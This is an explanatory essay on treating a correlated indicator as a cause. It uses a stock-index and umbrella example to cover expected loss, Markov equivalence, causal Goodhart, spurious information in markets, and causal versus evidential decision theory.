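# Treating a correlated indicator as a causal signal, and what the mistake costs

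## What the mistake is and how its cost is measured

An indicator is a variable that someone watches, or tries to change, because it is correlated with an outcome they care about. Sailors watch barometers for storms, and doctors watch blood pressure for heart disease. Someone can be right about the correlation but wrong about the reason for it, for example by believing that the indicator causes the outcome when it doesn't. Economists, statisticians, decision theorists and AI alignment researchers (who try to get AI systems to pursue what people intend) have written about this mistake, often under different names.

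Suppose an agent, either a person or a computer program, checks a stock index every morning to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because it thinks a falling index causes rain. The index is the indicator and rain is the outcome. This belief is obviously false, but more plausible versions of the mistake are easy to find. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) mentions a firm that advertises heavily every December and credits the campaign for holiday sales that might have come anyway.

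### Four ways for index and rain to go together

Suppose the agent's diary shows that rain follows falls in the index more often than it follows rises. This could be a coincidence. The weather could also be affecting the index. Traders in a wet city might get gloomy and sell, and *'O Sole Mio* (2024) lists studies that report links between weather and stock prices. A common cause, such as the season, could be affecting both. Or the index could cause rain, as the agent believes.

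The philosopher Hans Reichenbach combined the last three possibilities into a principle. Under this principle, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), when two events happen together more often than their separate probabilities imply, either one causes the other or an earlier event causes both. The barometer is the standard example. A drop in atmospheric pressure lowers the mercury and makes a storm more likely, but the mercury does not affect the weather. If the pressure drops and a broken barometer fails to register it, the storm is just as likely as if the barometer had worked.

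Coincidence needs separate treatment because Reichenbach's principle is about probabilities, and the agent's diary holds only a sample. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both been rising for centuries, so years of high water tend to be years of expensive bread, though the two are unrelated. Each year's figure resembles the one before it, so the records contain far fewer independent observations than they appear to. This reply defends the principle against the example, but many ordinary cases also consist of measurements that drift over time, and excluding them all would leave the principle with little to explain. For the agent, a long diary of two drifting series can look impressive and still provide no evidence of a causal connection.

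### Observing a value and setting it

A causal graph represents each of these explanations as a diagram. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second. The arrows can't form a loop, but real systems often contain feedback, as when income affects spending and spending affects income. Ambuehl and colleagues explain that the usual fix is to give each variable a separate node for each period, so that today's income affects tomorrow's spending without creating a loop.

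Leaving out an arrow denies a direct effect, so missing arrows matter as much as the ones drawn. The agent with the umbrella assumes a graph with one arrow, from index to rain. Its causal model is misspecified if the true graph has no arrow, has the arrow reversed, or has a third variable pointing at both.

Arrows matter because observing a value is different from setting it. Write x for a value of the indicator and y for a value of the outcome. P(y | x) is the probability of y given that someone has observed x. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone steps in and sets the indicator to x. This intervention cuts the indicator off from its usual causes, which on the graph means erasing every arrow that points into the indicator and leaving the rest alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill. Normally the knob and the igniter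 determine the flame. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it sets the flame directly, which changes how the meat cooks but does not turn the knob.

One of Reichenbach's examples shows how far apart the two probabilities can be. The leading man and leading lady of a touring theatre company eat at the same restaurants. In the numerical version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Reichenbach's principle, the food is bad on one night in ten. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if the food is bad and 0.1 otherwise. Each is therefore ill on 17% of nights, and both are ill on 7.3%. Given that the leading lady is ill, the probability that the leading man is also ill is 0.073/0.17, or about 43%. But if an understudy makes her ill by putting something in her tea, her illness is no longer evidence about the restaurant, and his chance of being ill stays at 17%.

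The same comparison works for the index. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and, wherever the association is real, rain follows half of all falls.

| Link between index and rain | Chance of rain after a fall the agent observes | Chance of rain after a fall someone forces |
|---|---|---|
| None (the diary is a coincidence) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rain → index | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Index ← common cause → rain | 0.5 | 0.3 |
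| Index → rain | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that only watches has only the information in the middle column, where the last three rows look identical, so keeping the diary for longer will not help it tell them apart. Statisticians call graphs over the same variables "Markov equivalent" if they imply the same pattern of associations. The graph with an arrow from rain to index is Markov equivalent to the one with the arrow reversed. A hidden common cause can fit the diary just as well.

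### Three mistakes and one that only looks like them

"Mistaking correlation for causation" is a loose phrase, and it covers at least three mistakes that have different remedies.

An agent can trust an association that does not exist, in which case its P(y | x) is itself wrong. This error is easily confused with a causal one, as a well-known joke correlation between margarine consumption and the divorce rate shows. *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* (jsteinhardt, 2018) presents it as a case where a good predictor is not a cause. Rafael Harth objected in a comment that nobody expects margarine to go on predicting divorce, so the example shows a coincidence in the data rather than a causal misreading. Harth seems right about the example, but the post's main distinction still holds. Noise misleads people who have too little data, whereas a misspecified model can mislead them however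 much data they have. If the diary is a fluke, more independent observations will expose it.

An agent can also try to change the outcome by moving the indicator, for instance by paying to prop up the index to prevent rain. Even if the diary is flawless, this is an error, because the agent uses P(y | x) where the decision requires P(y | do(x)). *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) defines the error in nearly these terms, as aiming to influence variables that correlate with a goal but do not reliably cause it. The resulting failure is called causal Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The plainest case in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) is a teacher who alters students' grades, which raises the grades without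 teaching the students anything.

The remaining mistake is to forget that one's own action has altered the reading. Suppose the agent manages a large fund. It sells a big holding at nine, sees the index down at ten, and takes the umbrella. It was not trying to influence the weather, and the association in its diary may be real. But that association comes from days when it did not trade, and its own sale partly caused today's fall. Manheim and Garrabrant give a more realistic example, in which someone plans a wind farm from past wind speeds and then builds so many windmills that the wind speeds change.

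*On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality* (2021) formally models an agent similar to the fund manager. In the model, the outcome and the agent's action both affect the indicator. The agent's causal graph reverses the arrow between outcome and indicator and omits the arrow from action to indicator, so the agent treats the indicator as an external cause of the outcome.

None of this applies to someone who pursues a proxy knowingly. If an employer pays the agent a bonus for obeying the index, and the agent knows that the index has nothing to do with rain, it will carry the umbrella on the same days as the believer without having made a mistake. Ashton treats causal Goodhart as an error of inference, while Manheim and Garrabrant say that it requires no incorrect understanding, because the intervention can break the relationship whatever the person intervening believes. The two positions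 are compatible if "causal Goodhart" refers to what happens to the indicator and the goal, and "mistake" refers only to the belief. In a separate mathematical literature, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage from pursuing an imperfect measure depends on the discrepancy between measure and goal, and in particular on how often that discrepancy is extreme. Depending on this, and regardless of anyone's beliefs about causes, pushing the measure too far can be useless for the goal or actively harm it.

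### Putting a number on it

The loss from a mistake is the payoff of the best policy available with the same information minus the payoff of the policy the agent follows, both calculated from the true probabilities. Spiegler (2023), in *Behavioral Causal Inference*, similarly measures welfare loss relative to what the decision maker would do with correct beliefs.

The payoffs in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. An agent loses 4 points by carrying an umbrella, whether or not it rains, 10 by getting caught in the rain without one, and none by staying dry without one. If the chance of rain is p, leaving the umbrella at home loses 10p points on average, so the agent should carry it only when 10p is more than 4, which means when p is more than 0.4. Meteorologists have studied this type of decision since the 1960s under the name "cost-loss model".

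It rains on 30% of days, which is below the threshold. An agent that ignores the index therefore never carries an umbrella, and its average payoff is −3 a day. The index falls on half of days. The agent in the example believes that rain has probability 0.5 after a fall and 0.1 after a rise, which average to the correct overall frequency of 0.3. It carries the umbrella after falls and leaves it behind after rises.

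If those two probabilities are correct, the agent loses 4 by carrying the umbrella on half of all days and has a 0.1 chance of losing 10 on the other half. Averaged over all days, these losses are 2 and 0.5, so its payoff is −2.5. If the index and rain are independent, the average loss from the umbrella is still 2, but the chance of losing 10 on the other days is 0.3. That adds an average loss of 1.5, so the payoff is −3.5. The agent expected to do 0.5 a day better than if it ignored the index, but it does 0.5 worse.

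The index allows four simple policies in all:

| Policy | Payoff if rain has probability 0.5 after a fall and 0.1 after a rise | Payoff if index and rain are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Never carry the umbrella | −3 | −3 |
| Carry it after a fall | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| Carry it after a rise | −4.5 | −3.5 |
| Always carry it | −4 | −4 |

When the index and rain are independent, the best entry is −3, so the believer's loss is 0.5. All of the loss comes from days when the index fell, which are half of all days. On those days the agent takes the umbrella, for a payoff of −4, when leaving it at home would give −3 on average. On days when the index rose, the agent leaves the umbrella at home, which is the right choice made for a bad reason.

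The weather literature gives the same answer. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, has a formula for the average cost of relying on a forecasting system with no skill, which issues warnings at random. An index unrelated to rain is such a system, with a warning on half of all days, and its average cost under the formula is 3.5. Stephenson also derives how good warnings must be to beat never taking precautions. With the umbrella numbers, the index would have to fall more than about 1.56 times as often on rainy days as on dry ones, which means the probability of rain after a fall must exceed 0.4. The agent can therefore exaggerate the index's predictive value a fair amount without any loss. If the true probabilities of rain were 0.4 after a fall and 0.2 after a rise, half the difference the agent believes in, following the index would yield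 exactly −3 and the loss would be zero.

That agent would still be disappointed, since it expected −2.5, and disappointment is easy to confuse with loss. *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) uses the term "cost gap" for the difference between the cost a decision maker expects from a forecast and the cost that results. In the independent case, the umbrella agent expects a cost of 2.5 but incurs 3.5, so the gap is 1.0, twice the loss. The two measures can also rank forecasts differently. When Raeth and Ludwig compared two forecasting models on a simulated wind-power task, the model with the smaller gap had higher costs at some forecast ranges, though they suspect that averaging and limited data explain this.

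The measured loss also depends on the benchmark. Someone with perfect foresight would carry the umbrella only on rainy days and lose 1.2 on average. The believer loses 2.3 more than that, but most of the difference comes from not knowing the future, and an agent with entirely correct beliefs about the index would incur that part too.

A false belief also has to change a decision before it causes a loss. Had the agent believed the probabilities were 0.35 and 0.25, it would have been wrong about the index but would never have carried an umbrella because of it. Wrongly ignoring the index can also cause a loss. If the true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1, an agent that ignores the index gets −3 instead of −2.5. This loss of 0.5 is the same as the loss from believing in those probabilities when there is no association. With these payoffs, an agent unsure which case is true should follow the index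 if it thinks the association is more likely real than not.

The −2.5 depends only on the probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, which could be the same whether the index affects rain or rain affects the index. An agent that only uses the index to decide whether to carry an umbrella can therefore get the direction of causation wrong and lose nothing.

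## The view that a stable correlation is enough for prediction

Sailors were right to rely on barometers even though barometers do not cause storms. They only needed the reading to fall more often before bad weather than before good weather, and to keep doing so. By the same reasoning, an agent that thinks a stock index causes rain has made no practical error as long as the association is real and lasts, and the agent uses the index only to decide whether to carry an umbrella.

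### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) defends this use of statistics with the example of two policymakers. One faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, which is worth the money only if dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work, which requires knowing only the chance of rain. The paper argues that economists have concentrated on causal problems like the first and neglected prediction problems like the second.

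They separate the two problems with a derivative. Write a for the action, y for the outcome and π for the payoff, which depends on both. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

dπ/da = ∂π/∂a + (∂π/∂y) × (∂y/∂a)

The term ∂π/∂a is the direct benefit of the action when the outcome, y, stays the same. An umbrella's direct benefit depends on whether it rains, so calculating it requires a prediction of y. The other term multiplies the importance of the outcome by ∂y/∂a, the effect of the action on the outcome, which requires causal knowledge. Umbrellas do not affect rain, so ∂y/∂a is zero and only the prediction problem remains. For the rain dance, ∂π/∂a is zero, because in this simplified example dancing is useful only if it brings rain.

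With the umbrella payoffs used earlier, carrying the umbrella has a direct benefit of 10p − 4 points when the chance of rain is p, and the index matters only as evidence about p. If the agent instead paid to prop up the index to keep the weather dry, its return could come only from the causal term, which is zero.

Prediction and causal estimation can require different coefficients from the same data. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a regression that estimates one variable's coefficient as 1, give or take 0.001, and another's as 4, give or take 10. A forecaster would do well to replace the 4 with something smaller, perhaps zero, because such a noisy estimate may add more error to the forecast than it removes. Machine learning methods do this systematically by penalising large coefficients and choosing the penalty size that predicts best on data held back from the fitting. The resulting forecasts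 can be excellent even though the coefficients are poor estimates of causal effects.

Kleinberg and colleagues illustrated the value of prediction with hip and knee replacements under Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. Recovery takes months, so an operation on someone who dies within the year brings pain and expense for little benefit. Among 98,090 patients who had the surgery in 2010, 4.2% died between one and twelve months later. The researchers fitted a model to two-thirds of these patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and ranked the remaining third by predicted risk of death. Of the 1% at highest predicted risk, 43.5% died in that period, according to the paper's results table. The text gives 56%, but only the lower figure fits its statement that these patients account for a tenth of the futile operations. The researchers estimated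 that giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to other eligible patients would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also delay surgery for about 38,500 people who would have survived the year.

An old insurance claim can help predict survival without affecting it. The researchers also excluded deaths in the first month, since the surgery itself might have caused them.

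Even so, prediction and causation are harder to separate than the algebra suggests. Moving an operation from one patient to another is worthwhile only if surgery helps the new patient, and how much it helps is a causal question. Kleinberg and colleagues treated the benefit as known, though they did check whether the riskiest patients seemed to need surgery more, judging by their visits for joint pain, physical therapy and injections, and found no significant difference. Similarly, a school that can predict which students will fail still has to find out what would help them, and *Reimagining the machine learning life cycle to improve educational outcomes of students* criticises Kleinberg and colleagues' framework for leaving out this step from prediction to intervention.

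Psychiatrists have had a similar argument. Krishnadas and colleagues argued that a model which predicts without identifying causes could be useless to patients or even hurt them. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, called this overstated and misleading, because a clinical prediction model is meant to estimate a patient's probability of an outcome, and the variables that help may or may not be causes. Their general claim seems right. A doctor needs to know a patient's risk to decide how closely to monitor them, but needs to know what would change that risk only when choosing a treatment.

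There is also some evidence that umbrella problems are worth solving on a large scale. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. In each case they found a "free lunch", meaning large benefits at no net cost to the government. They concluded that governments should pay for more development and careful evaluation, but did not recommend expanding these particular programmes.

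### Two graphs with the same forecasts

The case for non-causal indicators can also be made mathematically, using the version of the umbrella example in which the index is informative. The index falls before rain on 25% of days and before dry weather on another 25%. It rises before rain on 5% of days and before dry weather on 45%.

An agent that believes the index causes rain would summarise these figures as a 0.5 chance of a fall, a 0.5 chance of rain after a fall and a 0.1 chance of rain after a rise. An agent that believes the approaching rain moves the index would summarise them as a 0.3 chance of rain, a 5/6 chance of a fall when rain is coming and a 5/14 chance of a fall when it isn't. If the index falls, both agents give rain a 0.5 chance. The first agent has already recorded that figure, while the second reasons from effect to cause and calculates it as 0.3 × 5/6 ÷ 0.5.

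For any probabilities, P(x)P(y | x) and P(y)P(x | y) both equal the joint probability of x and y. So the graphs X → Y and Y → X are Markov equivalent and always give the same forecasts, even though they represent opposite causal directions.

With more variables, observers can infer the direction of some arrows from the data. Verma and Pearl proved that two graphs are Markov equivalent if and only if they connect the same pairs of variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and have the same "v-colliders". A v-collider is a place where two variables both point at a third but have no arrow between them. The chain X → Y → Z and the common-cause graph X ← Y → Z connect the same pairs and have no v-colliders, so they are equivalent. The graph X → Y ← Z has one, and implies that X and Z are unrelated until someone takes Y into account, which observers can check. As Ambuehl and colleagues explain,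 an agent whose wrong graph is Markov equivalent to the true one predicts exactly as well as it would with the right graph.

People's probability judgments sometimes depend on which way they think causation runs. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked whether it is more likely that a blue-eyed mother has a blue-eyed daughter or that a blue-eyed girl has a blue-eyed mother. The two probabilities should be equal, but the overwhelming majority of subjects thought the first was more likely. Similarly, someone who wrongly thinks the index causes rain might trust it more than the data justify. They would then be wrong about the probabilities as well as the cause.

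A variable can also predict an outcome well because the outcome causes it. *Everything Is Prediction*, which treats prediction as the basic task of machine learning, gives this as a standard trap. Including such a variable can improve a forecast while invalidating any causal reading of the model.

### When a wrong graph biases the forecast

The defence also needs to cover wrong causal graphs that are not equivalent to the true one. Spiegler's *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?* studies an agent with unlimited data and a fixed causal graph. For each variable, the agent learns the true probabilities given what it believes are that variable's direct causes. It multiplies these probabilities to get a joint distribution over all the variables, then observes one variable and forecasts the others.

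Spiegler proved that the agent's forecasts are right on average, whatever the true probabilities, if and only if its graph is "perfect". This means that whenever the graph treats two variables as direct causes of a third, it also has an arrow between those two. In other words, it has no v-colliders. The graph with a single arrow from index to rain passes trivially, because it never gives anything two causes. (Choosing actions correctly takes a stricter condition.)

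For any arrow in a perfect graph, some equivalent graph has that arrow reversed, so observation alone can never show that its direction is wrong. The result therefore implies that an agent's forecasts can be systematically wrong only if data could contradict some of the agent's claims about causal direction.

The following example, in which the condition fails, uses the probabilities from the working-paper version of the article, Spiegler (2016), with weather in place of the abstract variables. Suppose that the index falls on half of days, and that low atmospheric pressure and rain each occur on almost exactly those days. On the rare days when the index falls without low pressure, or pressure is low without a fall in the index, it almost always stays dry. The agent sees the index in the morning but not the pressure. It believes that falls in the index and low pressure both cause rain but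 are unrelated to each other.

When the index falls, this agent reasons that pressure is low on half of all days, and that rain is nearly certain when pressure is low and very unlikely when it is high. It therefore puts the chance of rain at about 0.5. The true chance is nearly 1, because low pressure is almost certain when the index has fallen, but the agent uses the overall frequency of low pressure instead. After a rise in the index, the agent correctly expects dry weather. Its average forecast is about 0.25, although it rains on half of days.

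Other graphs do better with the same data:

| The agent's graph | Forecast after a fall | Forecast after a rise | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index → rain, pressure unconnected | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Index → pressure → rain | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Index → rain ← pressure | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| No arrows at all | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Truth | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent that thinks the stock market controls the atmosphere forecasts perfectly, and so does one that leaves pressure out. But if the second agent learns that low pressure causes rain, which is true, and adds that arrow to its graph without connecting pressure to the stock index, its forecasts get worse. Spiegler makes the general point that adding links to a graph can create a new bias.

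The last graph in the table has no arrows, so an agent with this graph ignores the index and forecasts 0.5 every day. The forecast is right on average because its errors cancel out, but it is useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella.

Biased forecasts don't always lower the payoff. If carrying an umbrella subtracts 4 points, the agent with the biased graph still carries it after every fall, because its forecast of 0.5 is above the threshold of 0.4, and it loses nothing from the bias. If carrying the umbrella subtracted 6 points, the threshold would be 0.6. The agent would then leave it at home every day and get wet on half of them, for an average payoff of −5. The best policy would average −3, so the agent would lose 2 points a day from the bias.

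Other people can profit from a bias like this. In one of Spiegler's examples, a shopper reads a product review that the seller may have sponsored. The shopper knows that sponsorship improves reviews but assumes that good and bad products are equally likely to have it. In fact, the seller sponsors reviews only when the product is bad, and then only half the time. If half of products are good, the chance that a product with a middling review is good is two-thirds, but the shopper thinks it is three-quarters. Averaged over all reviews, the shopper's estimate is 9/16 instead of 1/2. The seller can't raise that average any further in this model, even when sponsorship is almost free.

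Spiegler proved that if all the variables are jointly normal (each has a bell-shaped distribution, and so does every weighted sum of them), an agent's forecasts are correct on average whatever graph the agent uses. In such data, the best forecast of one variable from another is a straight line, so if the index is higher than usual by some amount, expected rainfall differs from its usual level by a fixed multiple of that amount. A wrong graph can give the wrong multiple, but the resulting errors cancel out because the index is above its average as much as below it. The result doesn't apply to the small case above because its variables take only two values and interact, with rain depending on the combination of index and pressure.

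Day-to-day forecasts in normal data can still be badly wrong. Suppose that the index and rainfall are independent, and that taxi fares are the sum of the two, measured in comparable units. Fares then have a correlation of about 0.71 with each. An agent who believes that the index drives taxi fares, and that fares drive rain, will multiply the two correlations and infer a correlation of 0.5 between the index and rain, when the true figure is zero. Ambuehl and colleagues report that 0.5 is the largest false correlation a three-variable chain can produce in this situation. They also give a medical version, in which researchers link salt to lifespan through its correlation with blood pressure. *Cheating with Models* (Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss, 2021) showed that as chains grow longer, the false correlation can come arbitrarily close to one, even if the model gets the distribution of every individual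 variable right.

The agent could avoid this error by comparing the index with the rain directly. The case for using non-causal indicators is therefore stronger for someone who relies on the observed association between indicator and outcome than for someone who bases a forecast on several associations and a story about how they connect.

### When the association is luck

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent knows the true probabilities. A real agent has only a limited record of past observations, and may have looked through many possible indicators before choosing this index. The main objection to relying on the correlation is that it may not exist outside that record.

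Chance adds noise to the estimated value of a signal and also biases the estimate upward. Suppose that the index has nothing to do with rain, which comes on 30% of days, and that the agent's diary covers ten falls in the index. The agent will adopt the rule "carry an umbrella after a fall" if at least five of those ten days were wet, since that puts the observed frequency above 0.4. This happens about 15% of the time, and the rule then looks beneficial in the diary. The other 85% of the time, the agent drops the rule and records a gain of zero. The measured gain is therefore sometimes positive and never negative, so its average is positive, here 0.21 points per fall. The real effect is an average loss of 0.15 points per fall, because the agent adopts the rule 15% of the time, and carrying an umbrella when the chance of rain is only 30% loses an average of 1 point compared with going without.

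Trying many indices makes this worse. If the agent tests twenty worthless ones, each on ten different days, there is a 96% chance that at least one will pass.

Rice (2026), in *Spurious Information in Large Markets*, calculated the size of this bias for investors using mutual information, which measures, in nats, how much knowing one set of variables reduces uncertainty about another. Rice assumes that the investor has constant risk aversion γ and trades at given prices, and that signals and asset payoffs are jointly normal. The most this investor should pay for a set of signals then equals the mutual information divided by γ. For an investor with a risk tolerance (1/γ) of $1 million, each nat is worth $1 million.

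Estimates of mutual information come from sample correlations, and these are almost never exactly zero even between unrelated series. With p assets, r signals and n observations, the estimate exceeds the truth on average by

B = ½ Σ [ψ((n − i + 1)/2) − ψ((n − p − i + 1)/2)], summed over i from 1 to r

Here ψ is the digamma function, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers. It always increases, so every term in the sum is positive. When there are few variables compared with observations, B is close to pr/2n. Rice calls B spurious information. B does not depend on the true relationship between signals and assets, so worthless signals and excellent ones receive the same average boost.

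With eight assets, four signals and 250 trading days, the spurious information is 0.066 nats. For an investor with a risk tolerance of $1 million, that is about $66,000 of false value per decision.

Rice checked the formula on daily returns of US industries from 1990 to 2026, measuring how much information the returns of eight carbon-intensive industries contain about those of four financial ones over 429 overlapping windows of 250 days. To create a case with no real same-day link, Rice shifted one group of returns in time within each window. The shifted returns gave an average of 0.0653 nats, almost exactly the 0.0660 that the formula predicts, even though real returns are not normally distributed. The unshifted returns gave 0.894 nats, or 0.828 after correction, so most of the measured information in this example was real. But it links returns on the same day, so an investor could profit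 from it only by seeing one group of returns before trading the other.

Rice also added series of random numbers to the financial returns, to serve as worthless market indicators. Eight of these series raised the measured information from 0.894 to 1.028 nats, and twenty-four raised it to 1.319. At $1 million per nat, the twenty-four random series appear to add $425,000. A company that sells financial data could therefore pad its product with irrelevant series, and a buyer who doesn't correct for the number of series would pay more for it.

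### Correcting the estimate and testing it again

Defenders of prediction can answer much of this by pointing out that an analyst can subtract spurious information, since it depends only on the number of variables and observations. After correction, Rice's estimates with eight and twenty-four random series added were 0.827 and 0.833 nats, practically the same as the 0.828 without them. Adding random series still makes the estimate less precise, and no correction can undo that. The kind of shrinkage that helps forecasters is not a good substitute for the correction. In a simulation with 0.436 nats of real information and eighty useless signals, a standard shrinkage method gave an estimate of only 0.004 nats because it removed the real relationship along with the noise.

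The formula also doesn't account for signals that an analyst tried and discarded, because it counts only those used together. For one asset and one index over a year, B is about 0.002 nats, or $2,000 for the same investor. But the best of a thousand unrelated indices would typically appear to be worth more than ten times that. An analyst who searched through all of them, reported only the best one and corrected for a single signal would remove very little of the false value.

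Testing on fresh data can expose flukes. Kleinberg and colleagues judged their mortality model on 32,695 patients whose records were not used to fit it, so flukes in the original group could not improve its score. The umbrella agent can do the same with a second diary. Out of a hundred worthless indices, about fifteen would pass the test on the first ten falls, and only about two would pass again on ten new ones. Diaries this short would also reject many good indices. An index that really does precede rain half the time has a 62% chance of passing each test, and so a 39% chance of passing both. Longer diaries reduce both kinds of error.

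Neither remedy helps if a real association later changes. Kleinberg and colleagues drew their test patients from the same year as the patients they fitted the model to, so the test could not show whether the model would work a decade later. In Rice's data, the link between carbon-intensive and financial industries was statistically significant in every window, but its corrected size ranged from 0.284 nats in January 1996 to 1.638 in April 2020. Rice also used past returns to build portfolios with as little risk as possible. With 250 days of data, the portfolios' later variance was about twice the predicted level. Estimation noise alone should have made it about 1.55 times the predicted level, and Rice attributes the excess to changing conditions and extreme returns.

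jsteinhardt explains with a picture why more data of the same kind would not help. Someone fits a straight line to one stretch of a curve. The line fits well, and it would also fit new points from the same stretch, but it goes badly wrong further along. The agent with the umbrella is in a similar position if the season causes both rain and falls in the index. Its forecasts will be good until something breaks one of those connections, such as the traders moving to a drier city or starting to trade on the forecast themselves.

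Causal knowledge can be valuable even to someone who only wants to predict, because it helps them anticipate when a correlation will fail. For example, a barometer carried up a mountain falls even in good weather, because it measures air pressure, which drops with height. A hiker who knows this will allow for the climb, whereas one who knows only that a falling barometer has always meant rain will turn back.

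## The view that acting well requires the right causal model

So far the agent has only read the index. But if it believes that a falling index causes rain, it could go beyond carrying an umbrella and try to prevent the rain by stopping the index from falling. Causal decision theorists and the computer scientist Judea Pearl hold that a correlation, however stable, cannot show whether this would work.

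### Paying to move the index

Suppose the agent can give up 1 point to push the index back up after a fall. It does this every time and leaves the umbrella at home.

In the agent's diary, rain follows a rise with probability 0.1. On a day when the index falls, the agent therefore expects to lose 1 point on the push and another 1 on average from rain. On days when the index rises by itself, it loses 1 on average, as before. Falls and rises are equally common, so the agent expects −1.5 a day, 1 point better than the −2.5 it would get by reading the index and carrying the umbrella after falls.

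If the season moves both the index and the weather, pushing the index has no effect on the rain. The chance of rain on those days is still 0.5, so the agent loses 1 on the push and 5 on average from getting wet. Its average payoff over all days is −3.5. The best policy with the same information still averages −2.5, so the agent does worse by 1 point a day.

| What the agent does when the index falls | Average payoff if the index causes rain | Average payoff if a common cause moves both |
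|---|---|---|
| Carries the umbrella | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Pushes the index up, leaves the umbrella | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| Pushes the index up, carries the umbrella | −3 | −3 |
| Nothing | −3 | −3 |

Half of the loss is money spent on pushing, and the other half comes from going without an umbrella on days when rain is likely enough to justify one. The agent paid to cancel a useful warning and now does worse than someone who has never heard of the index.

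Raising the penalty for a push increases the agent's loss until the agent stops pushing. The agent expects a push to save it from carrying the umbrella (4 points) and expose it to a small risk of rain (1 point), so it would accept any penalty up to 3. At a penalty just under 3, its loss would be almost 2 points a day. If the penalty is 1, an agent unsure of the causal graph should push only if it thinks the index is more likely than not to cause rain. The diary can't help it decide, because the same diary fits both columns.

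### Good news and good results

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright made the general argument in "Causal Laws and Effective Strategies" (1979). An insurer of college teachers had written to her that its policyholders live longer than other companies' customers, while conceding that buying a policy would not lengthen anyone's life. Cartwright argued that we need causal laws to distinguish strategies that work from those that don't, because laws of association can't capture the difference.

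Smoking is the usual example. In the 1950s, the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that some genetic trait might incline people to smoke and also give them lung cancer. Smoking does cause lung cancer, but philosophers have kept Fisher's story as a thought experiment. Suppose that smoking is harmless and half of people have the trait. Of those who have it, 80% smoke and 20% get lung cancer. Of those who don't, 20% smoke and none get lung cancer.

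In this imaginary population, 16% of smokers and 4% of non-smokers get the disease, but abstaining doesn't remove the gene. Suppose someone values smoking at 5 points and would lose 100 from the disease. If they don't know whether they have the gene, they face a 10% risk either way, so smoking yields 5 − 10 = −5 and abstaining yields −10. If they used the separate rates for smokers and non-smokers, they might instead calculate that smoking yields 5 − 16 = −11 and abstaining yields −4. They would then give up smoking, which is evidence that they lack the gene but loses them 5 points without lowering their risk.

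Evidential decision theory weighs outcomes by their probability given the act, here the 16% and the 4%. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would bring about. One way to calculate this, from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, is to list the possible states of everything the act can't influence, work out the act's payoff in each state, and average the payoffs, weighted by each state's probability regardless of the act. For the smoker, the states are having the gene and not having it, each with probability one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes evidential decision theory as tracking an act's auspiciousness and causal decision theory as tracking its efficacy. The two usually favor the same act, and when they don't, the entry advises choosing efficacy.

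Pearl reaches the same answer by replacing P(y | x) with P(y | do(x)) wherever the agent chooses x. In *Causality* (2000), he mocks choosing actions by P(y | x) with examples, some borrowed from Skyrms. Patients would avoid the doctor to make it less likely that they are ill, and workers would never hurry, because people who hurry have usually overslept.

The main objection to causal decision theory comes from Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has already put either $1 million or nothing in a closed box, and the agent may take that box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. The predictor put in the million only if it expected the agent to take just the closed box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is in the closed one. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on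 average and people who take both get $11,000. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and some add that it would be rational to become a one-boxer before the prediction is made. Whoever is right, the problem gives little support to the umbrella agent, because one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers, whereas agents that push the index end up poorer than agents that don't.

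### The evidential reply

Evidential decision theorists can deny that their theory recommends pushing the index by arguing that the agent is using its evidence badly. The agent knows that the index fell this morning and went back up only because of the push, but it calculates as if this were an ordinary day with a rising index.

The umbrella example supports this. Suppose the agent has records of earlier days on which the index fell and the agent pushed it. It rained on half of them, the same share as when the index fell and the agent left it alone. Once the index has fallen, then, pushing it gives no further information about the weather. The agent would compare −4 for carrying the umbrella, −5 for going without it, −5 for pushing and carrying it, and −6 for pushing and going without. It would carry the umbrella and not push, for an average of −2.5 over all days. Causal decision theory recommends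 the same choice, but the agent has used only ordinary conditional probabilities.

In the early 1980s, Ellery Eells defended evidential decision theory by arguing that if an act and an outcome are correlated only because they share a cause, someone who already knows about the cause learns nothing more about the outcome from the act. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, the cause "screens off" the evidence. In the smoking case, the gene presumably works by producing a craving. A person who feels the craving already has evidence of the gene, and lighting a cigarette adds no more. Eells considered it an advantage that this reasoning needs no concept of causation.

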